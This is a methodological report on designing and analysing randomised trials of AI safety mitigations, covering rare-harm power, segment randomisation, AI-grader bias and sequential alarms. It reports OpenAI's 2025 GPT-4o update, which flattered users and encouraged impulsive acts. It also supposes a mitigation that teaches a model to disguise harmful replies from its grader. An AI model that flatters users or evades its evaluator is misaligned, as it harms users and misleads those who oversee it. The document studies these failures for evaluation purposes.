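If the developer randomises users and measures harm accurately, the invented trial will almost certainly detect a 20% reduction in a harm that affects 30 in 100,000 users. It will probably miss the same reduction in a harm that affects 1 in 100,000, and it can't reliably detect either reduction within a single segment. These calculations are for the user-level design unless the text says otherwise.

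### How many harmed users does a trial need?

With 5 million users in each arm and a harm rate of 30 per 100,000, about 1,500 users in the control arm are harmed. If the mitigation prevents a fifth of the harm, about 1,200 users in the treated arm are harmed. The variance of a count of rare events roughly equals the count, so the standard error of the difference is about the square root of 1,500 + 1,200, or 52. The difference of 300 is therefore about 5.8 standard errors.

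At 1 per 100,000, the expected counts are 50 and 40. The difference of 10 is about one standard error, so the trial has only an 18% chance of finding a significant effect.

The usual sample-size formula gives the number of users needed in each arm:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\text{test}}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,\big[p_c(1-p_c)+p_t(1-p_t)\big]}{(p_c-p_t)^2}$$

Here *p<sub>c</sub>* and *p<sub>t</sub>* are the harm rates without and with the mitigation. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, and their squared sum is 7.85. If the harm is rare and the mitigation prevents a share *r* of it, the formula simplifies to a required number of harmed controls:

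$$n\,p_c\approx\frac{7.85\,(2-r)}{r^2}$$

The harm rate no longer appears on the right. A 20% reduction always requires about 353 harmed controls, which means 1.2 million users per arm at 30 per 100,000 and 35 million per arm at 1 per 100,000. For the invented trial, the formula gives these limits:

| Harm rate per 100,000 | Expected harmed controls | Smallest reduction detectable with 80% power |
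|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,500 | 10% |
| 10 | 500 | 17% |
| 1 | 50 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 5 | None |

In the last row, even a mitigation that prevented every case would leave five harmed users in the control arm and none in the treated arm. Five harms would all land in the same arm by chance 6% of the time, so the result wouldn't be significant.

Simulation before launch has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

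A developer could also count a more common event that tends to precede the harm, but a mitigation's effect on this proxy may not predict its effect on the harm. Schultzberg (2026) proves in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that this can happen even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy in every trial. The developer would need evidence from past trials that the two effects are correlated. In 183 experiments from the news site Upworthy, the effect of changing a headline on an AI model's clarity rating explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The rating wasn't designed to predict clicks, so a well-chosen proxy could be much more predictive.

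### The added cost of randomising whole segments

The segment-level design needs more users because users in the same segment tend to have similar outcomes. Because such correlation is common online, *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) presents new sample-size methods for it. The standard adjustment multiplies the number of users by the same factor as the variance. In the invented example, that factor was 13.7 when harm rates had a standard deviation of 10 per 100,000 between segments.

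The adjustment can mislead a developer who plans to recruit more users from the same segments, because the factor grows with segment size. With 10 million users, the standard error is about 4.0 per 100,000, so a true effect of −6 per 100,000 is only 1.5 standard errors from zero and the power is about a third. Even with unlimited users in the same 400 segments, the standard error would fall only to 3.9. To reach 80% power with 10 million users, the trial would need an effective number of about 114 segments instead of 26. The mixed design, which randomises users within the three largest segments and whole segments elsewhere, is more practical and would raise the power to nearly 90%.

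### Why the overall result doesn't settle any one segment

Suppose the developer randomises users and the mitigation prevents a fifth of the harm in every segment, from a starting rate of 30 per 100,000. The chances of detecting this within a single segment are:

| Segment, by size | Expected harmed controls | Expected harmed treated users | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 228 | 183 | 62% |
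| 2nd | 114 | 91 | 36% |
| 10th | 23 | 18 | 11% |
| 200th | 1.1 | 0.9 | Almost none |

The overall estimate can't make up for this. If the mitigation doubled the harm in the 200th segment instead of reducing it by a fifth, the overall estimate would change by only 0.03 per 100,000, far less than its standard error of 1.04. Even in the 10th segment, the harm rate would have to double before the trial had an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

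The mitigation may also work in segments where the result is not significant. If the counts in the two largest segments matched the table exactly, both would show an effect of −6 per 100,000. The result would be significant in the largest segment, at 2.3 standard errors, but not in the second largest, at 1.6. An analyst who compared the p-values would wrongly report that the effects differed.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on reporting randomised trials, recommends testing whether the effects differ from each other. For segments A and B, this interaction test uses

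$$z=\frac{\hat\tau_A-\hat\tau_B}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}}.$$

The guidance cites a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, but only 42% of those used interaction tests.

Interaction tests need a lot of data. If a trial is split into two equal halves, the standard error is √2 times the overall one for each half's estimate and twice the overall one for the difference between the halves. This is why *Design considerations in a clinical trial of a cognitive behavioural intervention* gives the rule of thumb that a trial large enough for its main effect can detect an interaction about twice that size. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many participants. In simulated medical trials, *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine* found that subgroup tests detected real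 differences only 6 to 18% of the time.

The invented trial is large enough for one such comparison. If the developer trained an output classifier on the languages that half the users write in, the trial has about 80% power to detect a difference of 6 per 100,000 between those users and the rest. A few such comparisons, written down beforehand, are more useful than 400 separate ones. Some researchers use a 10% threshold for interaction tests instead of 5% because they consider a missed difference worse than a false alarm, as *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* explains. That seems reasonable for a safety team if a positive result leads only to a closer look.

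### Making 400 comparisons

If a mitigation changes nothing, 400 tests at the 5% level should normally produce about 20 false positives, but far fewer when the harm is rare, because most segments will have too few harmed users for any result to be significant. With equal arms, an exact two-sided test needs at least six harmed users to reject at the 5% level, and if there are only six, all must be in the same arm. In about 330 of the 400 segments, the expected number of harmed users across both arms is below six.

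False positives are a bigger problem for common outcomes such as refusals. Suppose the mitigation raises the refusal rate in 40 segments, each by 2.8 times the standard error of that segment's estimate, and has no effect on refusals in the other 360. The developer could use any of three rules:

| Rule | Real increases found, out of 40 | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every p-value below 5% | 32 | 18 |
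| Limit false discoveries to 10% | About 20 | About 2 |
| Flag p-values below 5%/400 | 6 | Less than 0.1 |

The last rule, the Bonferroni correction, limits the chance of any false positives to 5%, but it misses most of the real increases. The middle rule is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, in which the analyst sorts the 400 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most 0.10 × *k*/400, and flags the first *k* segments. If the tests are independent, as they roughly are when the developer randomises each segment separately, on average at most 10% of the flagged segments are false positives.

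The 10% applies to the list as a whole. A segment that only just qualifies is more likely to be a false positive than one with a tiny p-value. The unflagged segments include about 20 with real increases, so the developer shouldn't describe them as safe.

### Shrinking the estimates towards the mean

Small segments usually have the most extreme estimates because they have the most noise. Shrinkage reduces this problem by combining each segment's estimate with the average effect:

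$$\tilde\tau_g=w_g\hat\tau_g+(1-w_g)\bar\tau,\qquad w_g=\frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}_g^2}.$$

The average effect is *τ̄*, and *σ<sub>τ</sub>* is the standard deviation of the true effects across segments. The analyst can estimate *σ<sub>τ</sub>*² by subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance of the segments' estimates. Noisier estimates get less weight.

Suppose the average effect is −6 per 100,000 and the true effects have a standard deviation of 4. Three segments might then look like this, with effects and standard errors per 100,000:

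| Segment | Raw estimate | Standard error | Weight on raw estimate | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | −9 | 2.7 | 69% | −8.1 |
| 10th | +14 | 8.4 | 18% | −2.3 |
| 200th | +53 | 38 | 1% | −5.3 |

The raw estimate for the 200th segment is based on four harmed users, three treated and one control, so it is sensible to ignore most of it. If the model is right, shrinkage also reduces the typical error in the 10th segment from 8.4 to 3.6.

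If the mitigation actually adds 14 harms per 100,000 in the 10th segment, the shrunken estimate would typically still show a benefit. It would show harm only if the raw estimate exceeded about +27 per 100,000, which would happen in about one trial in ten. For the shrunken estimate to show harm in the 200th segment, more than 20 extra treated users would have to come to harm, in an arm where about one is expected to.

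The same model can provide a warning if the developer also reports the probability that the mitigation increases harm in a segment. For the 10th segment, this probability is 7% before its data are included and 26% afterwards, even though the shrunken estimate is −2.3. A safety team should probably investigate that segment.

These probabilities assume that effects vary smoothly around one average. A classifier that can't read a language at all would violate that assumption. Schultzberg warns of a related problem in using a noisy offline test to predict a product change's effect on users, a method that also pulls predictions towards an average. In a constructed example that pooled two unlike classes of change, 10.6% of the approved changes in one class brought no benefit or made things worse, against a target of 5%. It is therefore safer to shrink estimates towards the average for similar segments,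 such as those with the same language, and to publish the raw counts alongside them.

### What happens when an automated grader counts the harms?

Nobody can read the conversations of 10 million users, so the developer would use an AI model to grade them. Its sensitivity is the share of harmed users it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of unharmed users it flags. For a true harm rate *p*, it flags

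$$\text{sensitivity}\times p+\text{false-positive rate}\times(1-p).$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same relationship to correct scores from AI graders.

With 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate, a fall in the true harm rate from 30 to 24 per 100,000 lowers the flagged rate from 127 to 121.6 per 100,000. The 20% reduction looks like 4% because nearly four fifths of the flags in the control arm are false positives.

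The absolute difference is less distorted, at −5.4 instead of −6, because false positives affect both arms equally and mostly cancel. They still add noise, and the effect is now only 2.4 standard errors from zero, which lowers the power to 68%. The trial would need almost six times as many users to match the precision it would have with a perfect grader.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% per user is also hard to achieve. If the grader had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each reply, a user with 50 replies would have a nearly 5% chance of at least one false flag.

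#### Correcting the grader with human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a grader's labels for everyone with human labels for a random sample. In each arm, the analyst calculates

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-f_j),$$

where *f* is the grader's label (1 for harm and 0 for none) and *Y* is the human one. The first term is the flagged rate among all *N* users, and the second is the average correction among the *n* users in the human-labelled sample. If the human labels are right, the estimate is correct on average however bad the grader is.

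*Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to treatment effects, using the known assignment probabilities. The paper tests this extension on a trial that paid 1,000 adults $1,000 a month for three years. With outcome labels for 10% of each arm, adding AI predictions and background data cut the variance of the effect estimates by 15 to 46% across 14 outcomes, compared with using the labels alone. The 95% intervals contained the full-data result 94.7% of the time on average. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of labels such a study needs.

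A random sample of labels doesn't work well for rare harms. Among 5,000 labelled users in each arm, only one or two would have come to harm. Even the best weighting of the grader's labels would leave a standard error of about 30 per 100,000, five times the effect. Lee and colleagues derive a condition under which using a fixed number of human labels to calibrate a grader gives a more precise estimate of a single rate than using those labels alone. This example misses that condition by a factor of about four.

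The labels are much more useful if the developer chooses where to spend them. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, divide the data into strata, label a chosen number of examples in each and correct the grader separately within each stratum. Here the natural strata are flagged and unflagged users. If human reviewers check only flagged users and make no mistakes, the results are:

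| Method | Estimated effect per 100,000 | Standard error | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | −6.0 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Grader's flags alone | −5.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Humans review 1,000 flagged users per arm | −5.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Humans review 3,000 flagged users per arm | −5.4 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Humans review all 12,400 flagged users | −5.4 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

Reviewing every flagged user would restore nearly all the lost precision, and a developer able to run a trial of this size can probably afford it. The reviewers shouldn't know which arm a user was in.

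The harms the grader missed are harder to check. About 3 in every 100,000 unflagged controls came to harm. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged users' conversations and found no harm, the upper 95% limit on the missed rate would still be about 30 per 100,000, as high as the total harm rate. The developer could search more efficiently by lowering the grader's threshold and reviewing the borderline cases.

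Fisch and colleagues' theory assumes a fixed number of strata, each with its own labelled sample. That suits a trial with only a few strata, such as flagged and unflagged users or a few language groups. With 400 segments, though, labelling even 100 users per arm in each segment would take 80,000 reviews, and reviewers would find no harm in most of them.

#### Errors that differ between the arms

The false positives cancel only if the grader makes them equally often in both arms. In general, the measured effect is

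$$J\tau+\Delta_{\text{sens}}\,p_t+\Delta_{\text{false}}\,(1-p_t).$$

*J* is the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate in the control arm, and the two Δs are the changes in sensitivity and in the false-positive rate between control and treatment. The bias therefore depends on how the grader's errors differ between the arms, not on its overall accuracy. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) traces this point to epidemiology.

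For rare harms, the last term is the most serious source of error. A mitigation might add a warning that mentions self-harm, which the grader sometimes mistakes for harmful content. If the false-positive rate rises from 0.100% to 0.106%, the measured effect changes from −5.4 to +0.6 per 100,000, and the mitigation appears to increase harm slightly. Adding users would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove this bias. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 87% would shift the result by only 0.7 per 100,000. Sensitivity matters more for common outcomes. In Schultzberg's example, where 65% of treated outputs are good, a three-point fall in sensitivity to good outputs turns a real improvement of 2 percentage points into an apparent decline of 0.25.

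A change in sensitivity can still matter if the developer trained the mitigation with the same grader, because the mitigation might teach the model to produce harmful replies in a form the grader doesn't recognise. If it did this for a fifth of the harms and prevented none, the flags would give the same −5.4 as a mitigation that worked.

There is good evidence that an AI grader's error rates differ between the systems it grades. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared three AI judges with software tests on 20 pairs of coding-agent versions. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's errors differed detectably between versions. Correcting the new version's scores with error rates measured on the old one increased the typical error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains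 that reusing a calibration can be so harmful because the correction divides by *J*, which is small when the grader is poor, and this magnifies any mismatch in error rates. On a set of biology questions, using the same calibration for two models favoured the worse one with high confidence.

The two arms of a mitigation trial may use the same underlying model, so their errors may be more alike than those of two coding agents. But even a small difference in false positives can hide an effect on a rare harm, so the developer needs fresh human labels from both arms. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that tests corrected with human labels kept the right false-positive rate on real judge data. The human labels also need checking, because errors in them carry over into the correction (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026).

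### Looking at the results before the trial ends

A developer will want to stop the trial early if the mitigation increases harm. Software companies do this in canary tests, which randomly give some users a new version before its full release. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) explains that these users still experience the new version's faults, so the company should detect the faults in real time and end the test as soon as possible.

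Checking an ordinary test repeatedly inflates its false-positive rate, because random variation could cross the threshold at each look. The rate rises less than proportionally with the number of looks because they share much of their data, but five evenly spaced looks at the 5% level still give a rate of about 14%, and 20 looks give about 25%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the rate reaches 100% with unlimited looks.

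#### Limits for a planned number of looks

Clinical trials commonly use group-sequential methods, which set stricter limits at each planned look at the data to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The table gives two standard sets of limits for five looks, in standard errors from zero. The last column shows where the estimate would typically be if the mitigation raised the harm rate from 30 to 36 per 100,000.

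| Users so far | Pocock limit | O'Brien–Fleming limit | Typical result if harm rises by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2.41 | 4.56 | 2.3 |
| 4 million | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.3 |
| 6 million | 2.41 | 2.63 | 4.0 |
| 8 million | 2.41 | 2.28 | 4.7 |
| 10 million | 2.41 | 2.04 | 5.2 |

The Pocock limits would stop this harmful trial at the first look 47% of the time, compared with about 1% for O'Brien–Fleming. The O'Brien–Fleming limits lose less power at the end because their last limit is close to the usual 1.96. A developer could reasonably use Pocock-style limits for harm and O'Brien–Fleming limits for benefit. However, a false alarm about harm may lead the developer to withdraw a useful safeguard.

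#### Tests that allow a look at any time

Anytime-valid tests keep their false-positive rate however often the developer checks the results. *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data* (Turner and Grünwald, 2023) presents one for yes-or-no outcomes in strata. The data arrive in blocks, each with a fixed number of treated and control outcomes from one stratum, so the method fits stratified block randomisation closely.

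The test works like a series of fair bets against the hypothesis of no effect. Suppose each block has one treated user and one control, and the developer bets that the mitigation raises the harm rate by half. The stake starts at 1. After each block, the developer multiplies it by the probability of the block's outcomes under the bet, divided by their probability if both users had the same risk, midway between the two rates in the bet. For a rare harm, this gives:

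- about 1.2 if only the treated user comes to harm;
- about 0.8 if only the control does;
- almost exactly 1 if neither does.

If the mitigation has no effect, a harm is equally likely in either arm, so the average multiplier is 1 and the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the results after every block and stop when the stake reaches 20, with a false-positive rate of no more than 5%.

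If the mitigation raises the harm rate from 30 to 45 per 100,000, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 150 users have been harmed. That takes about 200,000 users per arm, or 4% of the planned trial. A bad guess about the size of the increase would delay the alarm but wouldn't raise the false-positive rate.

The simplest way to combine strata is to multiply their stakes together. Turner and Grünwald also let strata share information, for instance by using results from all of them to estimate a common odds ratio. This speeds up detection if the strata are alike and remains valid if they aren't. In their simulations with three strata, where the treatment helped in two and hurt in one, every stratified method had more power than a test that ignored the strata. They also give intervals, valid at any time, for the average, smallest and largest effects across strata. If the lower limit for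 the largest increase in harm is above zero, the mitigation increases harm in at least one stratum.

However, they say the method can handle only a small number of strata. Estimating separate harm rates for both arms of 400 segments would be infeasible when many segments have only one or two harmed users. The developer could use about ten regional strata for the intervals. For the overall alarm, one guess about the relative increase for all segments may be enough, because the multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 don't depend on a segment's baseline rate.

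Anytime-valid methods usually need more data than a single test at a fixed date, and some never stop if the mitigation has no effect. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) therefore adds a second rule, which ends the test once the data show that any difference is small. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) extends these methods to harms that appear long after a user joins. In a real canary test with devices split equally between two software versions, its method detected an increase in memory failures almost immediately.

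Separate alarms for every segment would be much slower. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 400 segments below 5%, each segment's stake would have to reach 8,000 instead of 20. If harm rose by half, reaching 8,000 would typically take about 450 harmed users in the segment, and only the largest segment would have that many by the end of the trial.

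## What can go wrong on a live system despite correct randomisation?

Random assignment makes the two arms alike at the start. It doesn't stop people in one arm from affecting people in the other, and it doesn't help if the developer counts the wrong harm or changes the product during the trial.

No published trial seems to have block-randomised an AI safety mitigation across many deployment segments. The closest recent tests of chatbot safeguards used simulated users. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), by researchers at Stanford University and the testing company Vals AI, put 18 chatbots through 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers, with and without a system prompt designed for that age group. Without the prompt, failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back on an answer. Simulations like this can compare two versions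 of a chatbot in the same scenario, but they can't measure whether misuse moves to untreated accounts or whether real users tire of a warning. The best evidence on those problems comes from a policing trial in Bogotá and two trials on social media.

### When misuse moves to the control arm

Interference between the arms can exaggerate a mitigation's effect. In the user-level design, half of the 10 million users get the mitigation, which prevents 300 of the 1,500 harms that the treatment arm would otherwise have. Suppose these harms come from deliberate misuse, and half of the prevented cases move to control accounts. The control arm then has 1,650 cases instead of 1,500, so the trial compares 24 per 100,000 with 33 and estimates an effect of −9 per 100,000. If everybody had the mitigation, misuse could not move to unprotected accounts, and the effect would be −6 per 100,000.

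Let *d* be the share of prevented harm that moves to the control arm, *p* the share of users who get the mitigation, and *τ* the effect of giving it to everybody. The estimate then centres on

$$\tau\left(1+\frac{d\,p}{1-p}\right).$$

With *d* at one half, the estimate is −6.3 per 100,000 if the developer treats 10% of users, −9 if it treats 50% and −33 if it treats 90%, because the displaced misuse is spread over fewer controls. The segment-level design has the same problem if misuse moves from treated segments to untreated ones.

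#### How researchers measured displacement in Bogotá

Police forces face a similar question when they concentrate patrols on high-crime streets: do the patrols prevent crime or merely push it to nearby streets? Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, tested this with the city of Bogotá in 2016. Most criminologists at the time believed that nearby streets benefited too.

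Their units were street segments, each a length of street between two intersections. They chose 1,919 of the city's 136,984 segments, all with moderate to high crime, and used the 19 police stations as strata. Within each stratum, they first drew the patrol areas that would contain treated segments, then drew at most two segments from each area. For eight months, 756 segments got 77 minutes of patrols a day on top of the normal 92. A second random draw gave 201 segments better municipal services, such as street lighting and clean-up, and 75 segments got both.

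To measure displacement, Blattman and colleagues sorted the untreated segments by distance from the nearest treated one: under 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, or more. Crime that moves nearby should appear in the nearest group but not in the most distant one, so the difference between those groups estimates displacement. The distant segments provide a clean comparison for the treated ones. The researchers also tracked 77,848 segments outside the experiment that lay within 250 metres.

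Their best estimate was that the two programmes prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets but raised the total for the city by about 800, or 2%. That implies roughly 900 extra crimes on nearby streets, or about 12 per 1,000 streets over eight months. This increase is too small to notice on any one street, but across nearly 80,000 streets it outweighs the benefit. The 90% confidence interval for the total includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that crime rose, though it does appear to rule out a citywide fall of more than 2 to 3%.

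Earlier studies could easily have missed this. The median study had fewer than 30 high-crime spots in each arm. Most also looked for displacement only within about two blocks, or 150 metres, according to *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social policies.

The effect depended on the type of crime. Property crimes rose by an estimated 990 across the city, while violent crimes fell by 177. Neither change was significant alone, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief can try another street, whereas a fight that a patrol prevents may never happen. Something similar may hold for AI. A person who plans to misuse a chatbot has a reason to look for another account, but giving a better reply to a user in a crisis doesn't move the harm to someone else.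 Displacement is therefore a bigger worry for a mitigation against deliberate misuse than for one that protects vulnerable users.

Sorting segments by distance also complicates the analysis, because a segment surrounded by other high-crime segments will be near a treated one in almost every possible draw, whereas an isolated segment rarely will. A segment's distance group therefore depends partly on its location, and the analyst has to weight segments by how likely each was to end up in its group. Neighbouring segments also tend to fall into the same group, which Blattman and colleagues call "fuzzy clustering". This makes ordinary standard errors too small, and clustered ones don't help because the clusters have no fixed boundaries. The researchers used a randomisation test instead.

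The researchers in a policing study decided beforehand to ignore displacement, meaning crime that moves to other streets, if it was not significant at the 10% level. They later judged this rule too permissive, because displacement can miss that threshold and still be large enough to cancel the direct effect. Their method also can't detect crime that moves to a distant street, and missing that crime would make the policing look more effective than it was.

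#### Looking for displacement without a map

An AI developer usually can't measure the distance between accounts. A person who moves to another account may choose one with no visible connection to the first.

The developer can instead vary the share of users who get the mitigation. Suppose it randomly chooses half the segments to have 10% of their users treated and the other half to have 90%. If half of the prevented harm moves to controls in the same segment, the harm rate among controls will be about 30 per 100,000 in the lightly treated segments and 57 in the heavily treated ones. Without displacement, both would be about 30. With the uneven traffic of the invented example and harm rates that vary between segments with a standard deviation of 10, the gap would be roughly five standard errors. The trial would have about 80% power if a quarter of the prevented harm moved. (The overall effect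 then needs the stratified estimator, since the treated shares differ.)

This check fails if displaced misuse spreads evenly across the system, because the controls in every segment then look equally bad. The developer can then only track total harm, which has all the weaknesses of a before-and-after comparison.

#### When the benefit spreads

Interference can also make a mitigation look less useful than it is. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022) tested a prompt that Twitter showed to people about to send a reply that an algorithm rated as offensive. The prompt asked them to review the reply, which they could then send, edit or delete. Over six weeks in 2021, the trial enrolled 219,052 users when they first wrote such a reply and randomly assigned half to each arm. The treatment group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the control group's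 6.20. The total number of replies did not change significantly.

The prompt also seems to have affected people outside the trial. Of their replies to tweets that had qualified for the prompt, 3.1% were offensive when the tweet's writer was in the control group and 2.9% when the writer was in the treatment group. This comparison is less secure than the main one because treated users had withdrawn or edited some of their worst tweets, so the remaining tweets differed between the two arms. If civility does spread, counting only the treated users' own tweets misses part of the benefit. Any control users who received fewer insults may also have become more polite, which would shrink the measured effect.

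People who share a space affect each other even more directly. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* randomly assigned participants to six Reddit communities. Two had moderation that emphasised civility, two paid people to take part and two were controls. Everyone in a community reads the same posts, so testing the effect of moderation means comparing two communities with two others, however many people join them. A developer who tests a safeguard for group chats should count groups as well as people when judging sample size.

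### When the trial counts the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, comparing the new version with the old one on live traffic from a small number of users. OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. The results were favourable, as were most of the automated evaluations. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users seemed to like it. The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. By 27 April, the model's behaviour had led OpenAI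 to change the system prompt, and on 28 April the company began to restore the previous version.

A larger test would not have prevented this, because people tend to like flattery and can rate a model more highly for the same sycophancy that makes it harmful. OpenAI had also started training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so the test partly measured what the company had trained the model to achieve. OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy before deployment. Its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

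The episode also shows a limit of testing changes one at a time. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, and it initially judged that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A developer with two mitigations can randomise them independently, as researchers in Bogotá did with patrols and services, so that some users get both. In the user-level design, this barely reduces the precision of the estimated effect of either mitigation, but estimating how the two interact takes far more data. In Bogotá, reported crime fell by 57% on the streets that got both programmes, but there were only 75 such streets, they happened to start with more crime, and the estimate changed with the method of analysis.

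#### Rates and totals

*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a trial on r/science, a Reddit forum that then had 13.5 million subscribers. For 29 days, software posted the forum's rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The moderators changed the forum's code to hide from themselves which discussions had the rules, so that knowing this couldn't influence what they removed.

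In Matias's trial across 2,190 discussions, the rules raised the chance that a newcomer's comment would comply by 8 percentage points and the number of newcomers' comments by 70%. In the month before the trial, moderators had removed about 52% of newcomers' comments. If the rules lowered that to 44%, a forum that used to get 100 such comments and remove 52 would now get 170 and remove about 75, so its moderators would have more work even though a larger share of comments complied. Matias acknowledges that the total number of removals may have increased.

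The same could happen with a chatbot. If a mitigation cuts harmful replies per conversation by 10% but people trust the product more and have 20% more conversations, the number of harmful replies rises by 8%. The outcome in the invented example, the share of assigned users who come to harm, avoids this problem because assignment fixes the number of users in each arm. But it ignores further harm to a user who has already had one harmful reply, so the developer should also record the total number of harmful replies in each arm.

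The Twitter trial's outcome measure had a different weakness, because the same algorithm decided when to show the prompt and counted the offensive replies. Users edited 22% of prompted replies. Katsaros and colleagues classified 100 of these edits and found that 37% made the reply less offensive, but 27% only disguised or abbreviated a rude word. If the algorithm missed all the disguised words, it wrongly counted about 6% of prompted replies as improvements. Users deleted or genuinely softened about 17% of prompted replies, so the benefit is probably real but may be smaller than 6.4%.

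#### What guidelines for AI trials recommend

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 recommendations that bear on these problems. It concerns trials that give some people access to an AI system and measure the effect on those people, for example on how well they write code. Much of the advice also applies to trials of safety mitigations, although a mitigation is a different kind of treatment. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves trials.

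Under the guidelines, researchers should choose one primary outcome before the trial and link it to the decision they will make. They should also list possible harms in advance, such as over-reliance, and measure them the same way in both arms. Some harms, according to the guidelines, may appear only after long use or when people lose access to the tool. A developer could have listed excessive agreement as a possible harm of a friendlier model, even if the primary outcome was user satisfaction.

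The guidelines suggest a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new causal claims, which fits large trials less well than their other recommendations. Detecting a 20% reduction in harm with 80% power would then require about 600 harmed users in the control group instead of 353. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group, but for a rare harm, the number of harmed users would be a better basis for that exception.

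### When the product changes during the trial

The guidelines recommend that researchers "pin" the AI model, keeping the same version throughout the trial. On a live product, that could delay improvements for millions of users. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so a trial of several months would probably have overlapped with at least one.

If a model update reaches both arms at the same time, the comparison between them stays fair, but the result averages the effect over the old and new models. Suppose an output classifier prevents 6 harms per 100,000 users with the old model and none with the new one, which already refuses the dangerous requests. If the update arrives halfway through, the trial gives an average effect of −3 harms per 100,000 users. That figure is wrong for both models, and the developer needs the effect for the new one. The developer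 can get it by recording the date of the update and estimating the effect separately before and after it.

An update that reaches one arm first is much worse than one that reaches both at once. For example, if engineers exclude trial accounts from the first stage of a launch, and only the treatment arm is labelled "trial", the controls get the new model early. If that update prevents 6 harms per 100,000, a mitigation that prevents just as many would appear to have no effect.

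Blocks offer some protection against changes to the system during a trial. In the r/science trial described in Matias's preliminary report (2016), the software assigned discussions in blocks of ten, with separate blocks for ordinary discussions and for question-and-answer sessions with scientists. Partway through, Matias changed the software to wait two minutes before posting the rules, so that discussions an automatic filter removed immediately no longer entered the trial. Because each block contained both arms, the change affected treated and control discussions almost equally.

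Matias also found software faults in two discussions and dropped the whole block around each one, which left 2,214 of 2,234 discussions. This keeps the arms the same size but can still bias the result. If faults happen mainly in busy discussions that get the rules, dropping those blocks removes more busy discussions from the treatment arm than from the control arm. The bias must be tiny here because only two of more than 200 blocks were dropped, but it could be serious for a developer whose classifier fails more often.

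For such failures, the guidelines advise analysing all users in their assigned arm. If the classifier doesn't work for a random 10% of treated users, the measured effect shrinks from −6 to −5.4 per 100,000, which is the effect of deploying a classifier that sometimes fails. Excluding those users could be misleading, since failures may be more common at busy times or in unusually long conversations.

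#### Treatments that differ between segments or wear off

A treatment can differ between segments from the first day of a trial. A warning translated into 40 languages, for example, is 40 different texts. In Matias's trial on r/science, the message was longer in question-and-answer sessions than in other discussions and gave different instructions. Posting it increased newcomers' comments by 38% overall, but when Matias separated the two groups, he found a 59% increase in ordinary discussions and a reduction of about 65% in the sessions. The size of the reduction is very uncertain because the trial included only 24 sessions and Matias had not planned this comparison.

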